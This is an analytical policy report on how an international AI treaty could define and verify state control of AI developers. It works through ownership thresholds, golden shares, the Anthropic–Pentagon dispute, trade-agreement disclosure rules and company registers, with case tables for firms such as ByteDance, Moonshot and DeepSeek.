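ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture that took over parts of TikTok's US business in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reported. The threshold in the app law is 20%, and it is hard to think of another reason for the 19.9% figure. A Chinese co-investor with 0.1% would have brought the combined holding to 20%.

ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Abu Dhabi-backed MGX's 15% stake does not count towards the 20% threshold, because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list of adversaries.

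The 19.9% stake also covers only the joint venture, which handles data security and content moderation. TikTok's existing US companies kept advertising and e-commerce, and Trivium China found it unclear who owns the recommendation algorithm. According to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the law requires a sale to end any "operational relationship" between the app's US operations and companies tied to the adversary. A 19.9% shareholding does not settle whether this sale did so.

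Fortune (2026) compares the deal with Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 offer to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code. The two arrangements have much in common and differ mainly in who owns the shares. Congress had not accepted the earlier safeguards, so the change in ownership seems to have mattered more politically than the controls on what ByteDance could do.

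The Treasury required more than a stake below 50% in the case of Oleg Deripaska, a sanctioned Russian businessman. In 2019 it lifted sanctions on the energy and metals group En+ after he cut his stake from about 70% to just under 45%, but it also required a board with a majority of independent directors and limited the votes he could cast to 35%.

These two cases show that some owners respond to thresholds, but not how many. A cluster of stakes at 49% would suggest that many do, though owners also choose that figure for other reasons. For example, China capped foreign stakes in its securities firms at 49% from 2012 to 2018, so a foreign bank that held exactly that much was probably buying as much as it could. Better evidence would be an owner that reduced its stake to just below a new threshold soon after it was introduced, while keeping the same directors and contracts.

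## What control test an AI treaty could use

The main AI treaties and laws, adopted or proposed, do not use an ownership threshold to decide which developers they cover. The drafters of an owner-based exemption would therefore have to write their own test of state control.

### How AI instruments set their scope

Countries that join the Council of Europe's AI convention must apply it to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf", according to the text published by the Council of the EU. In its commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) defines a public authority as any public-law body, from a city to a supranational organization, or any private person exercising official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates a responsibility to it or directs it to act, for example under a procurement contract.

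Neither definition mentions share ownership. A private contractor acts for a public authority when it runs a city's welfare system, but a company partly owned by a ministry may not be doing so when it sells a chatbot to the public.

Each country must address the risks from other private companies, but it may choose how and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". In October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force.

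Both the convention and the AI Act leave out national security work, whoever does it. *Article 2* of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity involved. The Act's explanatory *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that the entity may be public or private. A private laboratory can therefore qualify for the exemption without a state shareholder, and buying a laboratory would not by itself give a government an exemption.

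Purpose is hard to observe, though. An article on the legal forum Verfassungsblog says it is hard in practice to tell national security from public security. One face-recognition system could serve both a spy agency and a police force. General-purpose models make this harder, since developers train them before anyone knows all their uses. Both instruments also exempt most pre-release research, so neither offers a model clause for training runs, which a treaty on advanced AI would probably regulate first.

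The draft treaties start with rules on training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Each government would promise not to conduct such runs or let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. It would also have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, whoever conducts it.

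Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, propose the same two thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the first article, which binds governments and everyone in their jurisdiction, as modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would prohibit "civilian or military" systems above its limit. None of these proposals sets different limits for state-owned and private laboratories.

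### Four possible definitions

A treaty with terms that depend on state control could define it in at least four ways. In the sample wording below, a "public body" is a ministry, regulator, city or public fund, or a company that one of them controls. A "key decision" is one about training, releasing or securing a model; admitting inspectors; approving the budget; or choosing senior managers.

1. Numeric threshold: "A developer is state-controlled if public bodies of one country together hold at least 10% of its capital or votes, directly or indirectly."
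2. Rights-based test: "A developer is state-controlled if a public body may veto a key decision, appoint a director or senior manager, or require the developer to consult it before a key decision."
3. Effective control: "A developer is state-controlled if a government can in practice determine or block its key decisions, by whatever means."
4. Rebuttable presumption: "A developer that meets the first or second test is presumed to be state-controlled unless it or its government shows that the government cannot determine or block its key decisions."

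The numeric threshold is the easiest test to apply to companies with published shareholders, but some laboratories have no shares. The Beijing Academy of AI, for example, is a non-profit institute with no shareholders, and WireScreen lists its head among the leaders of China's state laboratories.

An ownership threshold could also miss American government labs run by contractors. The Energy Department owns Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, but a subsidiary of the private company Honeywell runs the lab and employs its staff. If Sandia trained a large model, a threshold applied to that subsidiary would count the government's stake as 0%.

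A rights-based test has to specify which rights don't count. If it counted the usual investor vetoes over issuing new shares or selling the company, a start-up could be classed as state-controlled because a single public fund had invested on ordinary terms. This could happen with an investment from In-Q-Tel, a venture firm that American intelligence agencies fund, as well as one from a Chinese city's fund. The sample wording avoids this by leaving such vetoes off its list of key decisions.

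Effective control is the test closest to what a treaty would need to establish, but the phrase already has a demanding meaning in international law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, arming and training Nicaragua's Contra rebels did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

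Under that standard, a government that could veto every decision an AI developer made might still not count as controlling it without proof that the government had directed a particular training run. The sample wording is easier to meet because it counts the ability to block decisions as control. A treaty would need to say explicitly that this ability counts, or its judges might apply the court's stricter test.

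With a presumption of state control, the developer and its government would have to produce evidence to rebut it. It makes sense to put the burden on them because they have the shareholder agreements, board minutes and fund contracts. But they will only produce those documents if they want to show that the state is not in control.

### The tests applied to seven companies

The table applies all four definitions to what is publicly known. It includes US Steel, which is not an AI company, because it has the best-documented golden share.

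| Company | State's share of capital | 10% line | 25% line | Rights-based test | Effective control | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 8% | Outside | Outside | Outside | No sign of it | Does not apply |
| Beijing ByteDance Technology | 1% | Outside | Outside | Inside: a director and a say over the editor-in-chief | Possible over content, unproven over AI | Applies |
| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | 1% | Outside | Outside | Probably inside: apparently a state director | Unknown | Probably applies |
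| DeepSeek | About 5%, mostly without votes | Outside | Outside | No known right | Unlikely | Does not apply on known facts |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Inside | Outside | No known right | Unlikely | Applies |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, or 8.4% with Tsinghua University | Outside | Outside | No known right | No sign of it | Does not apply on known facts |
| US Steel | None | Outside | Outside | Inside: vetoes and a director | Yes, over plant closures | Applies |

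On these facts, the 10% line and the rights-based test cover none of the same companies. The 10% line covers only Moonshot, where no special right is known and the founder has a majority. It misses the Chinese golden shares and the American one, and a 25% line covers no company at all.

Even Moonshot's position depends on how the state's stake is measured. Without the national pension fund, the state's total would be 10.7%, barely over the lower line. The state's share of the votes could be zero. If the broadest definition of a state investor were used, the total would also be over the 25% line.

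The same method would have to apply to American companies. Moonshot's figure includes cities, provinces and a pension fund. American state and city pension funds together hold a few percent of the country's listed shares, and Intel would need less than two percentage points from them to reach 10%. A treaty that counted Shenzhen's finance bureau as part of the Chinese state but ignored California's pension fund would make China's share look larger by definition.

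Lowering the threshold to 5% would add Intel. It might also add Zhipu and DeepSeek, depending on how the test treats a public university and partly state-owned investors. It would still miss the ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries.

The rights-based test does better on those two, but it could identify the wrong company in a corporate group. If the engineers who train ByteDance's models work for a sister company of the one with the state director, the test would classify the company with the director as state-controlled, even though it trains no models, and miss the actual developer. The definition should therefore include state rights in any company that can direct the developer, and applying it would require evidence of which companies can do so.

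Which companies the test covers also depends heavily on which decisions the treaty lists. If the treaty counted only vetoes over AI development, neither the editorial veto at ByteDance nor any of the vetoes at US Steel would qualify, and both companies would be covered only because the state appoints a director. If the list included limits on selling the company, the test would cover Intel, because its grant agreement bars a transfer of control to certain foreign buyers. It would also cover other companies that took American chip subsidies on similar terms.

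Four rows could change if more documents became public. Unpublished articles of association or investor agreements could grant special rights at Guangzhou Lujiao, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zhipu's row is the least likely to change, because Hong Kong's listing rules generally require early investors to give up their special rights when a company lists.

A judgment of effective control cannot fill these gaps by itself. An assessor who looked at Guangzhou Lujiao today would have to answer "unknown", but the treaty would still need to classify the company as state-controlled or not. A presumption of state control would settle the classification unless it was rebutted. Moonshot could probably rebut it by showing who votes the funds' shares. For ByteDance, the Chinese government would have to show that its director has no real influence over AI development. US Steel would have great difficulty rebutting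 the presumption, because the US government stopped it from winding down a plant.

### Norway's one percent

A 1% threshold would classify the two Chinese subsidiaries as state-controlled, but it would also treat Norway as controlling much of the world's listed AI industry. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and its holdings include Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

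The rights attached to the shares distinguish these cases. The Norwegian fund has ordinary votes and no right to appoint Nvidia's directors or approve its managers. No percentage threshold can separate the cases, because Norway's share of many technology companies is larger than the Chinese state's share of the ByteDance subsidiary.

The fund does try to influence companies. It votes at nearly all their shareholders' meetings, publishes its votes in advance and in 2023 set out how it thinks boards should oversee AI. It voted against Elon Musk's pay packages at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, but the other shareholders approved them. If a state with 1.5% of the votes wanted a developer to stop a training run, it would have to persuade the other shareholders, and even then the board would usually have the final say.

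Norway's finance ministry also bars the fund from holding more than 10% of the votes in almost any listed company. A treaty threshold of 10% would therefore rarely or never misclassify the fund's holdings as state control. But any threshold low enough to cover the known Chinese golden shares would misclassify the fund's holdings constantly, which is a strong reason not to rely on a number alone.

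### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the opposite case, in which a government holds no known shares in a developer but tries to change what the developer does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later talks, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

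On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he would otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. Rozenshtein, a law professor who described the meeting in Lawfare, thought the Act's ambiguities could help either side. Anthropic said the Pentagon had also threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to call the company a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon had never given an American company.

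Anthropic refused, and Hegseth ordered the designation on 27 February. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

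The Pentagon had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

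Anthropic would not count as state-controlled under either the numeric threshold or the rights-based test, since the federal government has no known shares, board seat or veto there. A judgment of effective control should give the same answer, because Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms even under severe pressure. Even Thayer (2026), arguing for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, assumed that Anthropic was making its own decisions when he complained of a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

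Anthropic may have been unusually able to refuse. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. A developer that sold mainly to the military might have given in within days. An assessor would then have reason to find that the government had effective control over that developer, even though its legal powers over both companies were the same.

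The Defense Production Act is a harder problem for the tests. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, explains that the Act could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. If having such a law counted as control, every American developer would be state-controlled, and so would every developer in other countries with similar laws. A treaty could instead count a compulsory order as control only once a government serves it on a named company. If Anthropic had been served with such an order, it would have become state-controlled for the decisions the order covered, even if its shareholders stayed the same.

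Chinese companies also resist their government, though usually less publicly. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the CAC, proposed AI rules that would have required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied against the draft while scholars published criticisms, and the final version in July was milder.

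An assessor should treat the general powers of China and the United States alike. Counting China's algorithm registration as control of every Chinese developer while treating the Defense Production Act as ordinary law would be inconsistent. Companies probably do find it riskier to defy Beijing than Washington, and Anthropic could at least take the US government to court. But an assessor would have to establish how freely companies can refuse from actual cases rather than from the names of the laws.

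The dispute also shows that a treaty can classify the same company differently depending on its customer. Under the Council of Europe's definition, Anthropic may have been acting for a public authority when it supplied Claude under the Pentagon contract, but it was not when it sold Claude to a bank. This distinction works well for a rule about how organizations use AI but poorly for a rule about training, because both customers were using models from the same developer.

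### Whether to name party organizations

A treaty could state that a Communist Party committee's rights inside a developer count as the state's rights, but China would almost certainly refuse to sign it. The proposal by Scher and colleagues depends on China helping to lead the coalition, so wording that China cannot accept would defeat its purpose. Beijing could also fairly object that the treaty singled out Chinese institutions while describing American ones in general terms.

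A treaty could use neutral wording that names no country, such as "any political body that a developer must consult before a key decision". In practice this would apply mainly to China and a few other one-party states, such as Vietnam.

The test would be easier to defend if its wording also covered American arrangements. US Steel's charter gives the power of consent to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and a clause limited to public bodies might not cover that. The phrase "any public body, political organization or office-holder" would cover both Trump's consent and a party committee's right to be consulted.

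Control is hard to prove even under a neutrally worded test. The presence of a party organization in a large Chinese company is almost no evidence of who controls it, and even a clause requiring the board to consult that organization does not show that the board follows its advice.

Party membership among executives would be a poor test of state control, because the Party has other ways to influence executives who are not members. A February 2025 list of 52 people leading China's AI industry, which WireScreen reproduces, marks seven as Communist Party members. Those seven are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. Under a membership test, most of the people who run Chinese AI companies would therefore appear independent of the Party.

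If the treaty counted only a binding right to be consulted as state control, its definition would probably exclude most large Chinese developers, and American negotiators might find the clause too weak.

A workable compromise would be to presume state control when a company's party committee has a binding right to be consulted. The company could rebut the presumption with minutes showing that its board had overruled the committee on important decisions. A committee without that right would count only if there were evidence that it had changed a decision, such as the news and advertising checks at NetEase.

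### How the best threshold depends on the clause

The right amount of evidence to require depends on what happens to a developer once the treaty classifies it as state-controlled. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that the state controls a developer. Let *F* be the harm from wrongly classifying a private developer as state-controlled, and *M* the harm from missing a developer that the state does control. Classifying it as state-controlled is the better choice if

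*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If state control exempts a firm from the treaty's limits, wrongly classifying a firm as state-controlled is usually worse than missing one that is, because the missed firm only has to obey limits it could have avoided. If the first mistake is four times as harmful as the second, the assessor should grant the exemption only when the probability of state control is above 80%.

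If a clause makes a government answer for any developer it controls, missing a state-controlled firm is the more harmful mistake, because a false alarm only makes the government answer for a company that it could have regulated anyway. If missing a firm is four times as harmful, a probability of state control above 20% is enough to classify it as state-controlled. A company that the assessor gives an even chance of being state-controlled would then count as private under the first clause and state-controlled under this one. The ratio of four is only an illustration, but the two clauses require the same strength of evidence only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

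Governments would also respond to the clause, and an exemption with a rights-based test would be particularly easy to exploit, because a government could free a laboratory from the treaty by taking one golden share in it. The Chinese state's stake in the ByteDance subsidiary cost about $300,000, and the US government's share in US Steel carries no economic value. Such a share would cost very little compared with training a leading model.

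An exemption for state-controlled laboratories needs a test that is hard to meet. The treaty could require the state to own the whole laboratory, or to employ its staff and appoint its managers. It would have to presume that every laboratory is private and make the government prove otherwise, because neither the government nor the company would want to rebut a presumption of state control.

A clause that makes governments responsible can use the looser definitions, since a government would have to give up shares or formal rights to avoid responsibility. It could get under a 10% ownership threshold by selling down to 9.9% and still keep its director, but to avoid the rights-based test it would have to give up both the director and the veto, which would reduce its actual power over the developer. Some governments would continue to give instructions informally, so the treaty would also need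 to let other countries present evidence of control where no formal right exists.

A treaty with both kinds of clause could make a government that claimed an exemption for a laboratory automatically responsible for everything the laboratory did. This would discourage governments from claiming private companies as their own, unless they expected nobody to find out what those companies were doing.

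### The case for no ownership test

The simplest way for a treaty to avoid these difficulties is to leave ownership out of the test. A model is equally dangerous whether a private company or a ministry trains it, and a government can already regulate both on its own territory. Under the draft treaties, inspectors would look for large training runs and the chips they need. One draft would require governments to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to infer a state's influence over a company from documents that companies seldom publish.

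The Council of Europe's experience supports this view. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, reports that the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the convention's unequal treatment of public and private actors. CAIDP thought the difference could create a significant loophole. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, likewise expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. A treaty that exempted state laboratories would open a similar gap in the public sector.

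This is a strong argument against using ownership to decide which laboratories must obey a training limit, but a weaker one for ignoring ownership altogether, because state control still affects how a treaty works.

One reason for a control test is enforcement. The draft treaties rely on each government to stop prohibited work in its jurisdiction, and Scher and colleagues want national police and intelligence agencies to help find undeclared chips. A government has less reason to investigate a laboratory it directs, or to report what it finds there. If inspectors knew which laboratories a government controlled, they could do more of the checking there themselves and rely less on its regulators.

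Governments will also press for special treatment of sensitive sites. The draft that accompanies the 2025 book would let inspectors vary their methods according to how sensitive a group of chips is for national security. Under that clause, a state laboratory could get lighter inspection even though the limit on training applied to it in full. A control test could prevent a government from claiming a private company's data centre as its own to keep inspectors out, though it would not determine how sensitive a site was.

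The strongest reason is that a government's promise to stop prohibited training "within its jurisdiction" does not clearly cover a laboratory that it finances and directs in a country outside the treaty. The book's draft partly deals with this by forbidding governments to fund banned research anywhere. But a government could direct a laboratory that somebody else paid for, and its promise not to train prohibited models itself would cover that laboratory only if the laboratory counted as part of the state.

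The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection rules for a country without nuclear weapons cover peaceful nuclear work in its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". An AI treaty could similarly bind every developer in a country's territory or jurisdiction, and use a control test only for developers elsewhere. Because control would make the government responsible for those developers, holding a listed right could create a presumption of control that the government would have to rebut. A government with a veto over a foreign laboratory's training runs would have to answer for them even if it owned no shares.

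## How declarations of ownership and control could be checked

Published work on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns chips and training runs. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, such as satellite imagery and inspections, for detecting unauthorized training or data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that use chips' security features, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. The ten methods include financial intelligence, but neither paper explains how to establish who owns or directs a developer. A treaty would have to borrow ways of doing that from trade law, company registers and auditing.

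### A procedure in five steps

The closest model is a chapter on state-owned companies in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a 2016 trade agreement that the United States signed but later abandoned. Most of its text survives in a successor agreement, which China has applied to join. Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* requires each government to list its state-owned companies within six months and update the list every year. If another government asks about a company on the list, the listing government must disclose its combined share of the company's capital and votes, any special rights it holds, and the government titles of officials on the board.

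An AI treaty could adapt this into five steps:

1. Each government declares the shares, warrants, special rights and board appointments that its public bodies have in every covered developer. It also declares any political body or office-holder that the developer must consult, and names the company in the group to which each right applies.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with stock-exchange filings, company registers and other governments' declarations.
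3. Inspectors ask the developer for its charter and shareholder agreements, and ask state-backed funds for their partnership agreements.
4. Governments report any change within 30 days.
5. If inspectors or another government dispute an entry, a panel decides the case by a fixed date.

A government with no stake or right in a developer should have to declare that too. Inspectors can later prove a written "none" false, whereas a government could excuse a missing entry as an oversight.

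Two governments would report any stake that a government holds in a foreign developer. If an Abu Dhabi fund owned part of an American developer, both the United Arab Emirates and the United States would declare it, and inspectors could investigate any mismatch. Only one government would report a stake in a domestic developer, so the developer should have to sign a declaration of its own.

The TPP's yearly update would be too slow for AI companies. DeepSeek's shareholder register changed in July 2026 and again in November, so a list drawn up on 1 July would not have shown either change until the following summer.

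The TPP's chapter on state-owned enterprises lets governments ask useful questions, but not about the companies that matter here. It covers a company only if the government has more than half of the shares or votes or can appoint most of the board. This excludes Intel, DeepSeek and the ByteDance subsidiary, so no government could use the chapter to ask about ByteDance's state director. The chapter's transparency rules also exempt a company if its revenue was below a threshold in any one of the past three years. The threshold began at 200 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or somewhat under $300 million. Most young AI laboratories would qualify.

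An AI treaty could copy the timetable that the Trans-Pacific Partnership sets for some disputes. One government has 15 days after a panel forms to send questions, and the other has 30 days to answer. A second round takes another 45 days. If a government does not cooperate, the panel "should draw adverse inferences".

In an AI treaty, the panel would have to draw the inference against whatever the government is claiming. If a government withholds documents while seeking an exemption, the panel should treat its laboratory as private. If it withholds them while denying responsibility, the panel should presume that it controls the laboratory. A developer could finish a large training run within the 90 days, so the treaty would also need a provisional classification.

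Written questions should come before any inspection of a company's offices. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. Such a demand is an open accusation against another government, which is politically risky. A routine questionnaire is much easier to send.

### American records

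Inspectors could check the US government's stake in Intel remotely because the contract is public. They could not do this for the laser start-up xLight or the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. Neither has public filings with the SEC, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026).

The US government's 30 known deals were spread over four agencies in July 2026, Roytburg found, with no single ledger to cover them:

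| Agency | Deals |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 17 |
| Defense Department | 7 |
| Development Finance Corporation | 6 |
| Energy Department | 2 |

(These add up to 32, presumably because some deals involve two agencies.)

A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their stakes "in different ways", depending on the law behind each stake. No budget document shows the rise in the value of the Intel shares, because federal budget rules count a share purchase only as spending.

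Two think tanks keep their own lists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* uses open sources to count deals. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) counts companies, leaves out the Development Finance Corporation's regular investments and includes pending deals. An inspector who compared the two totals would therefore find differences that don't come from hidden stakes.

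Roytburg reported that nine quantum-computing deals the Commerce Department announced in a single week were closer to outline terms than contracts, so a declaration would have to show which deals the parties had signed. In late July, the department planned to require equity from seven technology companies in return for federal money (Nitzberg, 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*).

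Some American stakes are also indirect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* describes a deal in which Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company, would issue roughly 10% of its shares to a joint venture. The Defense Department has 40% of the venture, and some of the other investors are unnamed. The department's indirect stake in Korea Zinc works out to about 4%, but the venture's own agreement determines who votes the full 10%. Inspectors face the same problem when they trace Chinese state money through partnerships.

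The United States would therefore have to compile a ledger of its stakes before it could sign an accurate declaration. This would take a few weeks for about 30 deals, and the main obstacle is that no one is required to do it. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a public register that would list each stake's cost, estimated value, rights, legal authority and exit terms. The government accepted closer supervision when it bought bank shares in the 2008 financial crisis, with a special inspector general reporting to Congress every quarter.

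Congress has begun to ask questions about the government's equity stakes. In August 2026, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026) published a letter requesting that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review the stakes in mining firms. In November, negotiators were deciding whether the annual defence bill should authorize the Pentagon to buy equity. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026) urged them to drop the idea, partly because Congress would have little control over the money afterwards. If the provision survives, Congress could sensibly add a duty to report each stake.

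Even a complete share ledger would omit US Steel's security agreement, which is unpublished. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the deal creates a trade committee of American employees, but that details of the committee are not public. Inspectors can get US Steel's charter more easily, because the company is incorporated in Delaware, which sells copies of charters to anyone who asks. Delaware does not, however, keep lists of companies' shareholders.

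### Chinese registers

China's public company register names a company's direct shareholders and directors, but it generally does not show the articles of association and does not include investors' side agreements.

Researchers can still learn a good deal by checking whether the same names appear at related companies. Sayari examined the companies through which the internet regulator's fund holds its golden shares and found the same people in several of them. Wang Yuan, for example, was a supervisor at both the company that invested in Weibo and the one that later bought into a Tencent subsidiary. Several names recurring across related companies are much stronger evidence than a single matching name, such as Zhou Mo's at Alibaba.

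Foreigners' access to this information is uncertain. The Chinese news site IT之家 read DeepSeek's November entry on the official register, and 郑 used Tianyancha, a commercial service that repackages register data. Several Chinese data services cut off or restricted foreign customers in 2023, but WireScreen, an American company, was tracing Chinese registers in August 2026, so foreigners can still get the data through specialists. The treaty could oblige each government to supply certified extracts, so that inspectors would not have to depend on a data vendor that might lose its access.

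Senator Rick Scott's office claims in a letter that China's amended Counterespionage Law treats information about state ownership and Party influence as a national secret. This cannot be true of all such information, since Zhipu disclosed its state shareholdings in its prospectus and the official register lists the national AI fund as a DeepSeek shareholder. But the law is vague enough that an analyst in Beijing may not want to compile the same facts for a foreign client. A treaty would need a clause protecting people who answer inspectors' questions.

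The Chinese register does not cover holding companies abroad. To get the shareholder list of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, inspectors might need Britain to join the treaty and extend it there. Otherwise they would have to get the list from the developer itself.

### Registers of beneficial owners

Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies, should help with such layers, but they are either closed to most outsiders or losing their contents.

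The United States has largely abandoned its register of beneficial owners. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners and promised to delete the information Americans had already filed (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

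The loss matters less for AI developers because the law had always exempted listed companies and firms with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in sales. But it did cover many of the small companies that people set up to hold shares, and inspectors would have found those entries useful.

The European Union has had registers of beneficial owners since a 2015 directive, but members of the public at first had to show a "legitimate interest" to see them, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). Later rules opened the registers to everyone, but the EU's top court ended general access in 2022. Under the newest directive, journalists, campaigners and academics qualify for access if their work relates to money laundering, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

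Kyckr, which sells register data, found that 23 of the 27 EU member states had made such access lawful, but only 44.4% of the registers, or about 12, were actually open to journalists and researchers from outside the EU. The Czech Republic closed its public register completely in December 2025 while it prepared new procedures. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had 12 working days to answer a request, Kyckr reported. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says a European platform will also connect the national registers, but describes it as a tool for authorities.

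China began collecting beneficial owners' names in November 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file. Only government bodies and firms with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks, can consult the register.

Treaty inspectors do not clearly qualify for access to the registers in any of the three places, because they would be looking for state control, not laundered money. The treaty would have to name them as authorized users. Even then, the registers would be of little help in identifying control by ministries and funds, because they list individuals.

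### Which claims inspectors could verify

The indicators of state control differ greatly in how well an outsider can confirm them. From easiest to hardest:

| Indicator | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct shares and named directors | Stock-exchange filing or certified register extract | A director's employer may be unclear |
| Vetoes in a charter | Certified copy of the charter | The company may have amended it since |
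| Indirect stakes | An extract or partnership agreement for every link | One missing link breaks the chain |
| Side agreements | Copies from the developer and the investor | There may be others |
| Informal influence | Minutes, testimony and court papers | It may leave no record |

Indirect stakes are harder to check than charter vetoes because each link in the ownership chain adds uncertainty. If inspectors could confirm any one link 90% of the time, they would confirm a complete chain of three links 73% of the time (0.9³) and a chain of five 59% of the time. A charter is a single document, so inspectors who read all of it can also prove that it contains no veto.

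Side agreements are hard to check for a different reason, which is that an inspector cannot be sure of having seen them all. One remedy is to make undeclared agreements unenforceable. The United Nations Charter takes a similar approach to treaties, since a government cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. An AI treaty could require its members' courts to refuse to enforce any government right in a developer that the government had not declared. A Gulf fund with an undeclared veto over an American developer would then be unable to enforce it in those courts. This would work less well for a government's undeclared rights in its own country's developers, because a government can usually get its way at home without suing anyone.

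Outsiders can fairly easily confirm that a company has a party organization, often from news reports, and the Chinese government could confirm it in one line of a declaration. The organization's effect on the company belongs in the table's last row. For example, Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping as both secretary of ByteDance's party committee and the company's editor-in-chief. Outsiders can confirm that Zhang held both jobs, but they cannot tell whether Zhang ever removed a video because the committee wanted it removed.

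The wording of the declaration form also matters. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2023), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, expect the American disclosure rule on Party officials to produce information that is "either irrelevant or misleading" to investors. A treaty's form would be more useful if it required the names of executives who also hold a Party post and a list of the company decisions that the party organization must see in advance.

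### A trial declaration for DeepSeek

WireScreen grades its figures by how it obtained them. A simpler version, with three grades, shows how much of a declaration for DeepSeek an outsider could fill in today. "Filed" means the entry comes from an official register, and "reported" means it relies on journalists' or analysts' accounts.

| Entry | What public sources show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company | The Hangzhou company, with registered capital of 19.92 million yuan | Filed |
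| Largest outside shareholder | Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership, with 17.265% | Filed |
| Who manages that partnership | A company 99% owned by the founder, Liang Wenfeng | Filed |
| State companies in the partnership | China Mobile's investment arm, with 7.65% of its capital, and others | Filed |
| National AI fund's direct stake | About 0.28% in July 2026 | Filed |
| AI fund's autumn purchase | Another 1 billion yuan | Reported |
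| State-backed share of the autumn money | 27% | Reported |
| Votes of the partnership's investors | None | Reported |
| State warrants or options | Nothing | Unknown |
| AI fund's special rights | Nothing | Unknown |
| Directors named by the state | Nothing | Unknown |
| Party organization | Very likely exists | Unknown |
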